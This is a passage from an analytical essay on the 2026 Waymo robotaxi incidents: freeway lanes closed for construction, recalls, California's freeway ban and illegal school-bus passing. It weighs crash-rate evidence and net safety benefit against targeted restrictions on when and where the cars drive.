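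The latest failures happened on freeways. Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times in April 2026, including five times on one day. On 18 May, seven cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo suspended freeway driving, updated the software and resumed on 25 June.

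*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, without collisions or injuries. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways because of "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones", as quoted in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere. In late November it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles twice, once over closed lanes and once over cars that did not stay stopped when police officers signalled them to.

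The incidents often came in groups because every car runs much the same software. If one car misreads a row of cones, the next one probably will too. Seven entries on one day are therefore closer to one independent result than to seven. But shared software also means one fault can send a whole fleet into a lane where people are working.

### What crash rates and violations reveal about each other

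A crash rate does not reflect a fault until the fault causes a crash. None of the illegal passes is known to have ended in a collision, so Waymo's crash rate would be the same if its cars had waited for every bus. This also applies to the incidents in closed lanes.

The violations at bus stops do not refute the crash rate. Waymo's cars had about three serious-injury crashes in 271 million miles, so no weak condition in the five areas, known or unknown, can have contributed more than that so far.

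The 32 recorded passes in Austin and Atlanta, all apparently without a collision, are too few to establish that passing a bus is nearly harmless. They show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 9% of such passes would end in a collision. Waymo has a better reason to expect a low collision rate. In its filing, Waymo points out that the sensors and software for detecting pedestrians kept working while a car passed a bus, and in the first known event the car had slowed to 5 mph. This argument is about how the system behaves in the specific condition, and investigators could check it by staging passes with a dummy child stepping out from in front of a bus.

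### The argument from net benefit

Supporters of deployment can acknowledge all these failures and still argue that the cars should stay on the road. By Waymo's figures, its cars had three serious-injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo estimated in March 2026 that its fleet was preventing roughly one such crash every eight days. At that rate, taking the cars off the road for three months to correct their behaviour around school buses would lead to about 11 more serious-injury crashes. That behaviour would have to cause a serious-injury crash every eight days to cancel the benefit, and no such crash has been reported.

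The people who avoid injury are as real as the children at a bus stop, although nobody can name them. Quartz reports that over 220 million miles, robotaxis had 93% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian than human drivers did. A regulator who bans the cars after a frightening video, and ignores the injuries that would follow, is choosing the less visible harm rather than being cautious.

The argument assumes that a Waymo trip replaces a trip by a human driver. Some trips may replace a bus ride or a walk, and robotaxis also drive empty between passengers. Teoh and colleagues note that extra traffic could reduce or reverse the benefit to the population. At a serious-injury crash rate 95% below the human rate, Waymo's cars could drive almost 20 miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before the number of those crashes rose. For the police-reportable crashes in the IIHS study, the limit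 is about three miles.

A harder objection is that robotaxis benefit everyone who uses the streets, while some of their risks fall on particular groups. Illegally passing a school bus endangers the children getting on and off, and driving in a closed lane endangers road workers. Neither group agreed to this. People commonly accept that an excellent overall survival rate does not excuse a hospital for neglecting one ward, and according to this objection, a good average safety record does not excuse neglecting the risk to these groups.

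Defenders can reasonably reply that a child who takes the bus also walks along streets and rides in cars, so what matters is the child's total risk, which may well have fallen. And if human drivers pass stopped buses more often than Waymo's cars do, the child is safer even at the bus stop. That comparison requires the failure rate per encounter for both kinds of driver. Without those rates, neither side can show whether the cars have made bus stops safer or more dangerous.

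### Restricting where and when the cars drive

A company can suspend service only under certain conditions, as with the braking system in low sun. The Austin district asked Waymo to stop driving only during the hours when children were travelling to and from school. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask whether Waymo had done so or planned to. Waymo declined the district's request because it believed its software corrections were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The incidents in January suggest that it was too confident in them.

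A rough calculation shows how much safety benefit such a suspension might have lost. Austin accounts for 21 million of the 271 million miles. If 15% of the driving there took place in those hours, the suspension would have removed about 3.2 million miles. At the fleet's average benefit, those miles would have prevented 0.6 serious-injury crashes. If the suspension also prevented 30 illegal passes, it would have reduced serious injuries overall as long as more than about 2% of such passes would have caused one.

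The 32 passes without a collision cannot show whether the true figure is above or below 2%. Waymo could argue that it is far below, because its cars watch for pedestrians and pass slowly. It could also argue that some of the human drivers who took over those trips would have passed buses too. The district could answer that the 0.6 is an average applied to one condition. If serious crashes are rarer in slow traffic at school opening time than at night, 0.6 overstates the harm the suspension would do.

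Numbers aside, the district can argue that a failure is harder to excuse once a company knows about it and can avoid it at little expense. The average human driver is a lenient standard. The new United Nations rules instead use a competent and careful driver, who would wait for the bus. A supporter of deployment might reply that a company forced to withdraw from every condition where someone finds a fault will learn slowly and lose the income that pays for improvements, and that human drivers will hurt people in the meantime. This is a reason to keep restrictions narrow and temporary, but it gives little support for having none.

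A restriction works better when the company can easily recognise the condition in advance. School hours and freeway locations are known ahead of time, but a road may flood within minutes. Waymo accepted restrictions for freeways and floods, although the flood restriction was the hardest of the three to enforce. It refused one for school hours, which would have required only checking the time.

California's decision on freeways follows this approach. The state let Waymo keep operating on surface streets, and nearly all the published evidence of fewer crashes comes from those streets. The restriction therefore protected road workers while giving up little of the measured benefit, although some passengers presumably went back to driving themselves on the freeway. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that, before lifting the restriction, the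 state wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. More miles with a low crash rate on city streets would not meet that condition.
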